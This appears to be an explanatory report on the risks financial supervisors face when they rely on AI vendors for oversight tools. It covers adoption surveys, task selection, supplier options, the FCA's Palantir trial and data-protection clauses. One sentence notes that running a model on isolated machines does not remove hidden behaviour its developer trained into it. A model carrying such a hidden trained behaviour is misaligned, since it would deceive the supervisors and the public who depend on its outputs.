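# Risks when financial supervisors rely on AI vendors for their oversight tools

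## What financial supervisors do and how they use AI tools

Financial supervisors are public authorities that continually check whether banks, insurers, brokers, fund managers and other financial firms are sound and obey the rules. Depending on the country, a supervisor may be a department of the central bank or a separate agency, such as a securities regulator, and it often writes the rules as well. Supervisors have used computers to process firms' reports for decades. Since about 2022, many have also begun testing or using artificial intelligence to read documents, rank firms by risk and look for misconduct. These tools are mostly built on models that outside companies own.

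### Prudential and conduct supervision

Prudential supervisors assess whether a firm can survive losses. They look at its capital (the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or policyholders lose anything), its liquidity (the cash and easily sold assets it can use to meet withdrawals) and how well its managers understand the risks they take. Conduct supervisors assess how a firm treats its customers and the markets. For example, they check whether a broker sells pensioners products they do not understand, or whether a trader is rigging a price. Many authorities also check firms' defences against money laundering.

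Countries divide this work differently. In its *Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) with the National Futures Association (NFA), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes its mission as protecting investors, maintaining fair, orderly and efficient markets, and helping companies raise capital. The NFA oversees firms that deal in futures and other derivatives. It is an industry self-regulatory body, not a government agency, and it supports the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal derivatives regulator. The NFA says its functions include registration, rulemaking, member monitoring and discipline.

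Firms send supervisors regular returns on their balance sheets, their trades or the complaints they have received, and staff add auditors' reports, news stories and tips. Staff then rank the firms, roughly by how likely each is to get into trouble and how much harm would follow. They use the ranking to decide where examiners spend their time. The NFA, for instance, takes a "risk-based approach" to choosing which members to examine, according to *A Look into the Future* (2025), a guide by the consultancy Kroll for firms awaiting an examination. In an examination, staff request files, interview managers, read board minutes and test a selection of loans, sales or trades. They write up what they find and tell the firm what to fix. Serious breaches go to enforcement, which can end in a fine, a ban or the loss of a licence. A firm can contest such a decision, so the supervisor needs evidence and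 reasons that will hold up. Staff use what they have learned when they next rank the firms.

Supervisors cannot see everything a firm does. A large bank makes more payments and trades in a day than an examination team could check by hand, and supervisors struggle to keep up with even the paperwork written for them. *Starting with the basics* (Prenio, 2025), a stocktake for the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, describes payment supervisors who receive lengthy audit reports every year from a large number of firms, with no common format; some are scanned pages and some are slides. The CFTC has lost 20% of its staff since fiscal 2024 while it faces growth in futures trading, prediction markets and digital assets, according to CDO Magazine's *AI Powers CFTC Efficiency Gains Amid Staffing Cuts and Market Complexity* (2026).

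Supervisors sample twice, first when they choose which firms to examine and again when they choose which files to open. Misconduct in the firms and files they don't choose mostly goes unrecorded. The past cases that an AI tool learns from therefore reflect where staff looked as well as where the misconduct was.

### Suptech and the companies behind a tool

Suptech, short for supervisory technology, is technology that supervisors use in their own oversight work. The term excludes the AI that banks and brokers use themselves, which supervisors oversee as part of their ordinary job. Suptech need not involve AI, but most new tools do. In an S&P Global article with guest authors from the company Digital Transformation Solutions, Fernández, Charnay and colleagues counted 390 suptech tools in that company's catalogue, 304 of them with AI. Of the AI tools, 61% were in deployment and the rest were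 prototypes or proofs of concept, while 76% of the tools without AI were in production.

These tools use two main kinds of AI. A classical machine-learning system learns from labelled examples, such as past transactions with known outcomes, by adjusting its internal numbers until it reproduces those outcomes reliably. Generative AI uses large models that a developer trains once on a vast body of text or other data, and that clients then adapt to many jobs, such as summarising or answering questions. Large language models are the ones that work with text. Training one from scratch costs so much that few companies do it, so banks and public bodies mostly use models they did not build, as the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance points out in *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026).

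A supervisor that uses generative AI is therefore usually at the end of a chain of suppliers.

| Party | What it supplies | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer, often a frontier AI vendor such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google | The trained model | The training data, the model's parameters, the timing of new versions and withdrawals, the terms of use, the price |
| Cloud host | The computers that hold the data and run the model | The physical location of the data, technical access to the machines, whether the service is up |
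| Integrator, such as Palantir | The working tool | Which documents the tool searches, the instructions that go to the model, the thresholds for an alert, what staff see on the screen |
| Supervisor | The task and the data | Which data goes in, who may use the tool, what staff do with the output |

An ordinary query passes through all four. Suppose an examiner asks whether a bank's board ever discussed a failed payment system. The integrator's software searches the supervisor's document store for passages that look relevant and sends them with the question to the model, which runs on the cloud host's machines. The model composes an answer from the passages, and the software shows it to the examiner, ideally with a link to each page it drew on. Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation. It can go wrong at any step. If the search misses the right minutes, even the best model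 will answer from the wrong ones. If the developer replaces the model with a newer version, the same question may get a different answer the following week, even though the supervisor has changed nothing.

One company may both develop and host the model, and a supervisor with its own engineers may do the integrator's job. The second arrangement is common. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 65% of the regulators it surveyed use internal workflows built on outside models, while 24% use no outside models and 46% use no cloud. A supervisor can depend on even fewer companies by running an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on its own machines. South Korea's central bank keeps its in-house model, BOKI, on a fully isolated network on its own premises, according to Fernández and colleagues.

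### What the tools do

Supervisors mostly use generative AI for routine office work with documents. Prenio found that the tools already in use mainly help staff draft and edit inspection reports, translate, and summarise filings and news. A typical example is FILLIP, an internal chat tool at FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. FINRA reports that its employees use it to summarise information and compare documents for material changes, and that some have used it in risk reviews of member firms. More ambitious tools were still in development when Prenio asked. One authority was building an application to analyse the minutes of bank board meetings and assess how far each director dominates the discussion, how much opinions differ and what was said that bears on the bank's reputational risk. An examiner would still have to read the minutes to check the application's conclusions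 about who dominates.

Tools that analyze documents can save a great deal of time. Italy's securities regulator, CONSOB, worked with the University of Trento to build one that looks for misleading sustainability claims in green bond disclosures. Fernández and colleagues report that it cut the analysis from four hours to ten minutes, but they give no error rate, so the figure measures only speed.

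Risk scoring ranks firms or products so that staff know where to start. The French prudential authority, ACPR, has a tool called Veridic that extracts the characteristics of life insurance products from the information sheets insurers publish and ranks the products by complexity. The payment supervisors with the unreadable audit reports have a comparable tool. One module turns scans and tables into text, and a language model then summarises the text by topic and grades how well the firm complies with the rules. According to Prenio, the supervisors use the grades to pick firms for the next examinations and for possible enforcement. A grading error has greater consequences than an error in a summary that someone reads and corrects, because a firm with a wrongly good grade may not be examined.

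In market surveillance, software learns normal trading patterns and raises an alert when trading departs from them. Deutsche Börse, an exchange operator that monitors its own markets but is not a public supervisor, combines this with analysis of social media sentiment across more than 70,000 assets. Fernández and colleagues credit the system with detecting manipulation in near real time. Market surveillance was the most common use of AI that the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found among public authorities. Even so, of the 74 authorities for which it was relevant, 23 (31%) had such a tool at least in a pilot, and only seven had fully deployed one.

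Language models are well suited to handling complaints, which arrive as free text and in large numbers. In the same survey, 21 of 103 authorities were piloting or using AI for this. One authority in Prenio's stocktake supports a body that settles disputes between financial firms and their customers and should decide similar cases similarly. The authority was developing a chatbot to let staff search the body's past decisions by meaning instead of by keyword and get a draft summary of each.

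The newest category is the agent, an AI system that receives a goal, splits it into steps, uses databases or other software, and adjusts its plan as results come in. So far, supervisors have mostly used agents to assist staff. One central bank told Fernández and colleagues in a confidential interview that its agent identifies high-risk categories at supervised firms and suggests next steps to analysts. The bank said that reviews that used to take a week now take less than a day, and that the agent raises issues that people checking by hand might miss. Outsiders cannot check these claims without knowing which bank made them.

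### How many supervisors use AI

Several surveys have tried to measure how widely supervisors use AI. The *State of SupTech Report 2025*, which the Cambridge SupTech Lab and Digital Transformation Solutions published in December 2025, covers 148 supervisors. This section cites its figures as reported by Fernández and colleagues. The trade publication Central Banking surveys a small group of institutions each year and published its latest results in *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* (2026). The surveys' results seem impossible to reconcile at first.

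| Survey | Who answered | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *State of SupTech Report 2025* | 148 supervisors worldwide | Stage reached with generative AI | Not yet applicable 36%, exploring 30%, piloting 16%, limited deployment 16%, sustained deployment 2% |
| Central Banking | 35 institutions, 2026 benchmark | Any AI use in supervision | More than 75%, up from 24.2% in the 2025 benchmark |
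| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | 130 central banks and regulators, October 2025 to January 2026 | AI at pilot stage or beyond, by type | Generative AI 52%, agents 28% |
| Prenio | 42 authorities in a suptech network, January to March 2025 | Generative AI for supervision | 32 experimenting, developing or using, of which 12 using |

Much of the spread in adoption figures comes from how surveys word the question. Asking about "any AI" will always give the highest number, because it counts both a classical fraud model from years ago and a single team that summarises filings with a chatbot. The threshold for counting an authority as an adopter matters just as much. In the *State of SupTech Report*, 2% of authorities have sustained deployment and continuous improvement, but the share rises to 34% when those with pilots and limited deployment are included.

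There is still a gap, because the Cambridge Centre's figure for the same technology, at a similar threshold and in roughly the same months, is 52%. The most likely reason is that the two surveys had different respondents. Participation in the Cambridge survey was voluntary, the answers were self-assessments, and the Centre warns that institutions more engaged with AI may have been more likely to respond. Only two of its 130 regulators were in North America. Prenio's respondents belong to a network for exchanging experience of suptech, so they are not a representative sample either.

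The tripling reported by Central Banking needs the most caution. Its survey had 35 respondents, so each one moves the result by almost three percentage points, and part of the jump could come from a change in who responded from one year to the next. The reported "more than 75%" is also slightly too high, because 25.7% of institutions reported no AI use, which leaves 74.3%, or 26 of the 35. An increase is still believable.

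Reported use can also be very limited. In most of the authorities where Prenio found generative AI, using it was optional for supervisors. Only one authority had an application that staff needed to complete a supervisory process. The 28% for agents also calls for caution because it includes pilots, and Fernández and colleagues describe only a handful of supervisors that prototype and test agents on low-risk work. A fair reading is that around the start of 2026, between a third and a half of supervisors had generative AI at least in a pilot, and very few depended on it.

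Supervisors have continued to adopt AI since then. ESMA (2026), the European Union's securities markets authority, reported in May that it had moved from experimenting with generative AI to using it in its operations, though it was still working on market abuse detection through proof-of-concept projects with national authorities. ESMA's *Annual Work Programme 2026* (2025) commits it to exploring AI tools for spotting anomalies and preventing market abuse. Under its digital strategy for 2026 to 2028, it also aims to share infrastructure, tools and contracts with authorities across the EU (ESMA, 2026). The French markets regulator, AMF (2026), has added AI to its tools for fraud detection, market surveillance and the analysis of regulatory documents. In the United States, the CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, said that the agency is building AI to police markets (Law360, *CFTC's Selig Says Agency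 Is Building AI To Police Markets*).

On 4 December 2026, *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026) reported that agencies are using AI to monitor exposures and communication. The article covers the NFA and ESMA, among others. Exposures are the amounts a firm stands to lose if a market moves or a trading partner fails, and monitoring them is much closer to the core of supervision than drafting letters is. Supervisors are wary that some of the tools are only loosely integrated into their organisations. In November, *AI ‘toys’ must be properly embedded, supervisors say* (Central Banking, 2026) reported the difficulty of staying agile while keeping data and governance in order.

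### The risks of using the tools, and of going without

Generative models sometimes produce fluent but false statements, and a false statement in an examination file can lead to a wrong finding against a firm. It is harder to notice when a surveillance tool misses a kind of misconduct, because it raises no alert, just as when firms behave well. *AI and the Future of Supervision* (2025), a volume on how AI will affect supervisory authorities, traces such problems to the models' opacity, their probabilistic workings and the biases in their training data. Staff may also come to trust a tool more than its record warrants, especially when it has been right for months and they are short of time. A supervisor that has built its routines around one company's model is exposed to that company's prices, outages and product decisions. The same company may sell to the banks under supervision, or have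 interests of its own in how the supervisor treats AI in finance.

Avoiding AI also carries risks. In the *State of SupTech Report 2025*, 54% of the supervisors said they lack the capability to assess or oversee AI tools and models, and 56% reported limited capacity to supervise technology-driven innovation. Fernández and colleagues conclude that inaction costs more than investment. They argue that slow adoption makes these problems worse because supervisors without technical experience will struggle to judge the models that banks use, and those who rely on periodic reports and manual analysis will be late to see trouble in markets where firms adjust their positions in real time.

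The argument is persuasive, but it comes partly from Digital Transformation Solutions, which has an interest in it because it runs a platform for digital projects in government. The size of the gap between financial firms and supervisors also depends on the measure. Fernández and colleagues compare the 2% of supervisors with sustained deployment of generative AI to the 30% of financial institutions that report full deployment, a ratio of one to fifteen. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance counts AI of every kind and puts 20% of regulators and 40% of firms at an advanced stage, a ratio of one to two.

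A supervisor can buy AI tools without gaining the skill to assess AI. The Cambridge Centre suggests that generative AI spread so fast because packaged products require little or no engineering ability from the buyer. An authority that subscribes to a chatbot may know no more about validating a bank's credit model than it did before. Fernández and colleagues accept that supervisors do not need to match firms' technology fully, and that independent validation and audits can partly make up for missing skills while supervisors develop them.

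The case for adopting an imperfect AI tool is stronger when reports would otherwise go unreviewed. An authority that has lost a fifth of its staff will leave more reports unread, and a tool that checks all of them with some errors may well find more problems than people who read a few carefully. Whether it does has to be measured, and depends on the task, the tool and its error rate.

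## Choosing the task, the supplier and where the data sits

A supervisor that wants an AI tool has to decide what the tool will do, who will supply it and whose machines will hold the data. The task comes first, because it determines how capable the model must be and how sensitive the data is. A supervisor that signs with a supplier first may end up looking for uses for the supplier's tool.

### Which tasks to hand over

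The most important properties of a task are how much harm an unnoticed error would do and how easily staff can check the output. An authority can sort its tasks in five steps.

1. Split the work into tasks that each end in one output, such as a summary, a score or a draft paragraph. "AI for examinations" is too broad to assess, because it covers both fetching a file and proposing a fine.
2. For each task, write down the worst plausible error, who would suffer from it and whether the authority could put it right afterwards. Consider both wrongly clearing a firm and wrongly accusing one.
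3. Measure the checking. Give an experienced examiner a dozen outputs, plant errors in some of them, and record how many she finds and how long she takes. Include omissions, which are harder to spot than false statements.
4. Decide how far to hand the task over. If errors do little harm and staff catch them quickly, check only a sample of outputs. If errors are harmful but easy to catch, have a person check every output. If they do little harm but are hard to catch, treat the output as a hint. If they are both harmful and hard to catch, keep the task with staff, or run the tool beside the existing method until there is evidence that it works.
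5. Repeat the exercise whenever staff start using the output for something new.

Counting the time spent checking a tool's output often changes whether the tool seems worth using. Suppose an examiner needs four hours to read a report that the tool summarises in a minute. If checking the summary properly takes three hours, the tool saves about one hour, and on a busy day she will be tempted to skip the check and save all four. Each use of a tool also needs its own assessment, which is easy to forget. The payment supervisors in Prenio's stocktake, for example, use one tool both to summarise audit reports and to grade firms.

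**Summarising a public filing** is a good first task. The likely errors are a misstated figure or a missed disclosure. If each sentence of the summary links to the relevant page of the filing, a reader can check a figure in seconds. Omissions take longer to find, so it helps to give the tool a fixed list of questions and require an answer to each, even if the answer is "not mentioned". Staff can then check those answers with a quick search of the filing. Because the filing is public, the authority can use almost any supplier.

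**Ranking firms for examination** is riskier than it looks because mistakes can go unnoticed. If a firm is ranked low, examiners don't visit it, so the authority collects no evidence that the rank was wrong. The mistake may emerge only years later, when the firm fails or its customers complain. Staff can ask whether the reasons for a rank make sense, but they can't check it against a known right answer. One cautious approach is to let the tool add firms to the examination list but not remove any that staff consider urgent. An authority with capacity for 60 examinations might fill 50 places by its existing method and ten with the tool's choices. If the tool proves useless, the authority wastes at most ten examinations and misses whatever examiners would have found at the ten firms they skipped.

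**Drafting a finding against a firm** has the most serious consequences of the three. Much of a draft is easy to check, because an investigator can compare each factual sentence with a document in the case file. It is hard to check whether the tool has left out evidence in the firm's favour, and no document in the file settles whether the conduct broke a rule. It therefore makes sense for the tool to build the chronology and draft the factual passages, linking every claim to its source, while investigators search separately for evidence in the firm's favour, decide whether the conduct broke a rule and write the reasoning. A fluent draft may still influence their judgement, so the authority also needs rules that keep the decision with accountable staff.

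Drafting parts of a finding is therefore a better use for a tool than ranking, although a single error in a finding looks far worse than one in a ranking. But drafting relies on case files, which contain some of the most sensitive confidential supervisory information an authority has. That rules out suppliers that would be fine for public filings.

The UK's conduct supervisor, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), intends to draw a similar line. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, prepared a speech for 22 October 2026 describing how AI agents would help staff review cases and spot gaps in intelligence, while human specialists would still make the difficult judgments, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews*. The plan depends on someone recognising which judgments are difficult. If the agent sorts the cases, a case it wrongly treats as routine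 may never reach a specialist, which is the same problem that a bad ranking creates.

### Five ways to obtain a tool

Many of the strongest models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the parameters private and clients can only use the model as a service. A supervisor can access a closed model directly from the developer, or through a cloud host or an integrator's product. It can also run an open-weight model itself or share a tool with other authorities.

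| Option | Capability | Cost | Control | Who else may see the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model through the vendor's interface | Newest models first | Little to start, then a charge per use | The vendor decides on versions and withdrawals | The vendor and its cloud host |
| Closed model in the supervisor's own cloud account | Often the same models, sometimes later | Charge per use, plus cloud engineers | The supervisor sets location, access and logs; the developer still decides on versions | The cloud host |
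| Integrator's platform | Depends on the model underneath; strong at joining datasets | Licence and set-up fees, with less engineering in-house | The integrator designs the data links and the screens | The integrator, the cloud host and sometimes the model developer |
| Open-weight model on the supervisor's machines | About three months behind on general benchmarks | Hardware and specialist staff, mostly up front | The supervisor decides on everything, including when to change versions | Nobody outside, if the network is isolated |
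| Tool shared among authorities | Depends on the model the group picks | Split among members | The group decides together | The authority that hosts the tool, its suppliers and, if members pool data, the other members |

If a supervisor uses the vendor's interface, every question and attached document goes to the vendor's servers. The vendor may keep copies for a time to look for misuse, unless the contract forbids it. If the supervisor uses the model through its own cloud account instead, the cloud company runs a copy of the model in its data centres, and the supervisor's software reaches it over a private connection from where the documents are already stored. The model's developer does not normally receive the text, but the cloud company may still see it.

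An integrator mainly sells the connections between datasets. An authority that keeps complaints in one system, trade reports in another and case files in a third may gain more from joining these datasets than from a better model. But the rules for joining them, such as when two records count as the same person, end up inside the integrator's product, which makes it harder for the authority to change suppliers.

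An authority that runs its own model gives up much less capability than it used to. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026, based on benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. That model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Chinese. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind, which is the relevant gap for an authority whose government won't allow a Chinese model. Running a model on an isolated machine stops it from sending data back to its developer, but does not remove any bias or hidden behaviour that the developer trained into it.

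A three-month lag matters little compared with the time an authority needs to buy, test and approve any tool. If that takes nine months, the authority will be using either a nine-month-old closed model or an open-weight model equivalent to a twelve-month-old closed one, and either can probably summarise a filing. The gap could matter more for agents that work through long investigations, where small differences in reliability add up over many steps. Raschka's figure is also an average over general tests, none of which involves reading bank examination files, and it applies to the best open-weight model, which may need more hardware than a small authority can afford. A smaller model that fits on one server will be further behind.

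The Bank of Korea runs its AI model, BOKI, in-house on an isolated network, so no supplier can read the questions staff ask or be forced by a foreign court to hand them over. But the bank needs its own engineers and hardware, and someone has to bring in each update and new outside document manually. Isolation also doesn't protect the bank from insiders. Staff who can search every file through the model can learn things that folder permissions would have hidden, so the tool has to respect those permissions.

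Smaller authorities that cannot afford such a team may do better to share a tool, as ESMA hopes EU authorities will. A group can split the cost of engineers and bargain harder with vendors, but it will probably move more slowly because its members have to agree on requirements. Confidentiality laws may also prevent members from pooling case data, though they can avoid this problem by sharing the software and the contract while each keeps its data in a separate store. If they share a flawed tool, they will all miss the same things.

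Most of these options use the public cloud, meaning computers that a company such as Amazon or Microsoft rents to many clients. BIS Working Paper 1309, from the Bank for International Settlements, finds that authorities using the public cloud are about 47% more likely to have working AI tools. This figure, which cloud sellers may quote, is a correlation and doesn't show that using the cloud causes the difference. Authorities that chose the cloud may also have larger technology budgets, more engineers, bolder managers or more permissive secrecy laws, all of which would help them build AI tools anyway. Some may have bought cloud services because they had already decided to use AI. Better evidence would come from following the same authorities before and after a change in the law let them use the cloud. Even if the cloud does help authorities build working AI tools, those tools may be poor.

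A supervisor can combine options, sending public filings to a vendor's interface and keeping case files on its own machines or in its own cloud account. This only works if the tool permitted for confidential text is about as convenient as the vendor's, and if the supervisor blocks staff from entering confidential text into the vendor's tool. Otherwise, someone facing a deadline will paste an examination report into whichever tool works better.

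### The FCA's trial with Palantir

The FCA chose an integrator's platform in 2026, when it hired Palantir, a US data analytics company, for a 12-week proof of concept in fighting financial crime. The contract award record, *Enterprise Search Decision Intelligence PoC* (2026), describes the aim as "true enterprise search across all FCA datasets". Investigators would be able to search databases, documents and free text at once, using software that queries each source and presents the results together. The technology news site The Stack reports that the trial began on 30 January under a £375,000 contract. That is £31,250 a week, close to the £30,000 that the law firm TLT gives in *FCA turns to AI to fight fraud*.

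Members of Parliament questioned the FCA about the contract on 24 March, and the transcript, the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), is the fullest public account. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, said the authority's systems already process more than 53 million intelligence records a day. The systems match people to firms, link addresses and draw on over 20,000 social media sources to find networks of fraud. The Guardian reported that Palantir's Foundry software would have access to data including case intelligence files, lenders' reports on suspected fraud, consumer complaints, emails and recordings of phone calls (Hickman & Rose, *Christopher Houssemayne du Boulay in The Guardian on FCA's AI contract*, 2026).

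Several companies bid for the FCA work that Palantir won. Rusu called the procurement "a completely blind process" and said that the FCA's leaders do not influence the scoring or know the winner in advance. She did not say whether the people who scored the bids knew which company had written each one. When an MP suggested that Palantir must have been best in class, Rathi replied that it was an eligible bidder and had won. He added that excluding it would have meant a lower-quality proof of concept.

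Blind scoring protects a contract from favouritism, but scorers can only weigh what the authority has put into the criteria. Yuan Yang, a committee member, asked whether the FCA had discussed with central government how much data Palantir already handles for the health service, the armed forces and the police. Rusu answered that this is not part of the procurement process. If an authority wants to consider a bidder's other public contracts, its exposure to foreign law, its exit terms or its business with supervised firms, it has to write them into the tender before bids arrive. A weak process can stop a contract as well as delay it. The London mayor's office blocked a £50 million Palantir contract with the Metropolitan Police because it was not satisfied that the force's process had ensured or demonstrated value for money, according to *UK urged to end NHS contract with US AI firm Palantir*,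 an AFP report carried by AJ Bell.

Ian Phoenix, the FCA's director of data, technology and information, said the day before the hearing that Palantir acts strictly as a data processor. In UK data protection law, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor may only follow the controller's instructions. Phoenix added that the FCA has full control of the encryption keys and hosts all the data in the UK, The Stack reports. Rusu told the Treasury Committee that the FCA keeps the trial's data in a separate storage area so that Palantir cannot link it to data from other public bodies. She said that the contract restricts the work to security-cleared staff and that the FCA would receive confirmation at the end that all the data had been destroyed. Kerry Berchem, a lawyer at Burges Salmon, writes in *FCA trials cutting edge technology to assist in the fight against financial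 crime* that the trial's protections also include a ban on training with the data.

**What Palantir could see.** Rusu's answers on this point seem to contradict each other.

| Question from Yuan Yang | Rusu's answer |
|---|---|
| Which datasets will the FCA put into the trial? | "They" will get "all the information that we use to identify financial crime." |
| Does that include the names and addresses of people under scrutiny? | Yes, but Palantir is only a processor: "They will not have access to the underlying intelligence." |

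Both answers can be true if "they" means Palantir's software in one and Palantir's employees in the other. Rusu hinted at this when she added that only the platform and the software would process the intelligence. The FCA could give the software access to the records without giving Palantir's employees access. It would copy the chosen records into storage it controls and encrypt them with keys it holds. Palantir's software would run beside that storage under its own account, which the FCA would authorise to decrypt the records. When an investigator searched for a name, the software would decrypt the relevant records in the computer's working memory and show the investigator any matches. Palantir's employees would have no login to this live system and would fix faults using invented records. Network rules would stop the software from sending anything out.

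Rusu did not describe the set-up in that much detail, and a real one can differ from it in several ways. Engineers who tune a search tool usually want to check its results, which is hard without real records. The clearance requirement suggests that some of Palantir's staff would work inside the environment, but it is unclear from the testimony what they could see there. Each software update from Palantir would also run with permission to decrypt. A supervisor in this position should ask for a list of the accounts that can read decrypted data, with the name of the person or program that uses each one.

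Rusu also denied that Palantir would work across all FCA datasets, although the award record uses almost those words. Most likely, the record describes the capability on trial and Rusu was describing the data the FCA had decided to load. The difference matters less than it seems to, because the information used to identify financial crime probably includes the most sensitive material the FCA holds.

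**Onward use of data.** Jim Dickson, another member of the committee, asked whether the FCA could be certain that Palantir would not keep data for its own purposes. Rathi replied that this would break both the contract and the law, but that no major public body could promise with 100% certainty that every supplier will comply. It therefore matters whether the FCA would notice a breach. Asked about independent oversight, Rusu cited contractual certifications, the Official Secrets Act and the FCA's control over the system's architecture, and confirmed that the FCA's own supplier management teams do the auditing. TLT also raises concerns about the use of live data where synthetic data might have served, and about the insight a supplier gains into how the FCA investigates. Deleting the data does not remove that insight, because an engineer who has seen which patterns trigger an inquiry will remember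 them, and that knowledge would interest any firm that wanted to avoid one.

**Privacy concerns.** Christopher Houssemayne du Boulay, a business crime lawyer at Hickman & Rose, pointed to the FCA's power to compel firms to hand over material in bulk during an investigation. That material inevitably covers customers and employees who aren't suspected of anything and had no say in where it went. The FCA's replies about processor status, keys and cleared staff concern security. They don't answer the harder question of whether the trial needed those people's data.

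**US access to data.** The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US statute, lets US authorities order communications and cloud companies under US jurisdiction to hand over data they possess or control, even if it is stored abroad. Hosting the data in the UK therefore doesn't settle whether US authorities can obtain it. Rusu assured the Treasury Committee that the Act does not apply and mentioned that the FCA remains the data controller, but that status comes from UK law and does not by itself decide what a US court can order. Control of the encryption keys is the better argument. According to an AFP report carried by AJ Bell, the MP Martin Wrigley warned in June that US authorities could use the law to reach the FCA's data. Palantir replied that tight encryption made it technically impossible to comply without the FCA's direct involvement.

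Palantir's reply is convincing for stored data if the FCA alone controls the keys. It is less convincing when the system is in use, because the software has to decrypt records to search them, and a company under a court order might be able to change its software. The same concern applies to the cloud host. Rusu said the data sits in an "S3 bucket", and S3 is Amazon's storage service, so a second US company was probably involved. Replacing Palantir with a British integrator on the same cloud would therefore remove only part of the exposure.

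The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026) calls Palantir the most concerning example of the public sector's reliance on a few large technology providers, and also names Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The committee argued that other companies can supply the same kind of software. Palantir's UK head, Louis Mosley, accused the committee of putting "the politics of the playground before public services". Rathi had told the Treasury Committee that he could understand the concern about dependence, but that the FCA needs best-in-class tools to enforce the law against financial crime. Steve Smart, the FCA's joint executive director for enforcement and market oversight, added that criminals are the quickest to exploit new technology.

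**How the trial ended is unclear.** The twelve-week trial began on 30 January and was due to end on 24 April, but AFP still described the arrangement as under trial on 3 June, so either the FCA had extended it or AFP's wording was imprecise. In October the Treasury Committee again asked the FCA about its relationship with Palantir, according to Investment Week's *Treasury Committee probes FCA leadership on whistleblower enquiry and Palantir relationship* (2026). That month the FCA also announced plans to become an "agentic regulator" and automate more of its supervisory work, according to Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*. By early December 2026 the FCA did not appear to have published the trial's results, confirmation that Palantir had deleted the data, or a larger contract with the company. TLT had expected a full rollout if the trial succeeded.

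The trial would be easier to judge if the FCA had said in advance what would count as success. Smart told the Treasury Committee that the purpose was to see what value Palantir adds, but did not name a measure. Before a trial begins, a supervisor can avoid this problem by publishing what it will measure, who will decide on a larger contract and when it will report.

### Data controls to demand

The safeguards in the FCA's trial are close to a standard list, and other supervisors can ask for the same ones. Each addresses only one risk, so an authority needs several.

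**No training on inputs.** The contract should forbid every supplier in the chain from training models on the authority's questions, documents or results. A narrowly worded clause may still allow the supplier to use the data to test models, improve its product or build embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text and make it searchable. Someone who obtains embeddings can often reconstruct much of the text, so the contract should treat them as confidential data too. The authority can do little to check compliance, because it can't inspect the supplier's training runs. The clause also doesn't cover copies that a vendor keeps to look for misuse, so the contract should separately limit how long the vendor can keep them, ideally to zero days.

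**Key custody.** Suppliers mean different things when they promise that a supervisor will control its encryption keys. The cloud host may create and store the keys and let the supervisor disable them, or the supervisor may keep them in its own hardware, outside the host's reach, and release them only for approved uses. The second arrangement protects stored data far better against theft and foreign court orders, but the tool stops if the supervisor's key hardware fails. Neither arrangement protects data while the software is processing it. Some processors can shield working memory even from the cloud host, which reduces this risk if the supervisor is willing to trust the chip maker and pay for the extra engineering.

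**Logging.** The system should record every search, every document it opens and every action by an administrator, and write the records to a store that the supplier cannot edit. Logs reveal misuse only after it happens, and only if someone reads them, so an authority might set automatic alerts for a few events that should be rare, such as a supplier's engineer opening a live record or an unusually large export. The logs are also sensitive, because anyone who saw a list of searches for one bank's name would learn that the authority is investigating the bank, even if every document stayed encrypted.

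An authority can mask data before it reaches the tool by replacing names and account numbers with codes and keeping the table of codes to itself. People can still work out identities from context, for example when a masked report describes a bank taking over a rival and only one bank did so that year. Masking also damages some tools more than others. A summary of a complaint is just as readable with codes in it, but fraud detection like the FCA's depends on matching people across records. If "Jon Smith" and "John Smith" receive different codes, the software can no longer detect that they may be the same person.

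Synthetic data, meaning invented records with realistic patterns, avoids exposing anyone. The FCA already supplies it to firms that test their own money laundering controls. It works well for testing whether a product installs properly, respects permissions and finds planted fraud networks. It can't show whether the product finds the networks that real criminals build, so a trial that starts with synthetic records will eventually need live ones. By then the authority will have dropped the bidders whose software failed on the synthetic data, and it can limit the live records to one type of case.

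**Deletion checks.** A certificate of destruction relies on the word of the supplier, which would be at fault if any data remained. An authority that holds the encryption keys can get stronger assurance by destroying them, which makes every remaining encrypted copy unreadable, including forgotten backups. The supplier may still have unencrypted exports, log entries, embeddings or screenshots in support tickets, so the contract should list each of these and let an outside auditor look for them. Some authorities may also want to plant a few fictitious firms in the data. If one of the names later appears in another product or a sales pitch, the data has leaked, though their absence is only weak evidence that it hasn't.

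A separate clause in the contract should require the supplier to tell the supervisor about any foreign legal order for the supervisor's data, to challenge the order where it can, and to hand over only encrypted copies if it loses. But a contract can't override a statute, and some orders forbid the supplier to tell its client. The safest way to protect information that could endanger someone if exposed, such as a whistleblower's identity, is to keep it out of the tool.

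## Checking a model that the supervisor cannot inspect

A contract can specify where a supervisor's data is stored and who may read it, but it cannot ensure that the tool gives correct answers. The supervisor has to test for that, usually without being able to inspect the model. Banks have long had the same difficulty because many buy credit scores and fraud detectors from outside companies. They call checking such systems model risk management, and US bank supervisors have published guidance on it for decades.

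### The US guidance on model risk

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance known to bankers as SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

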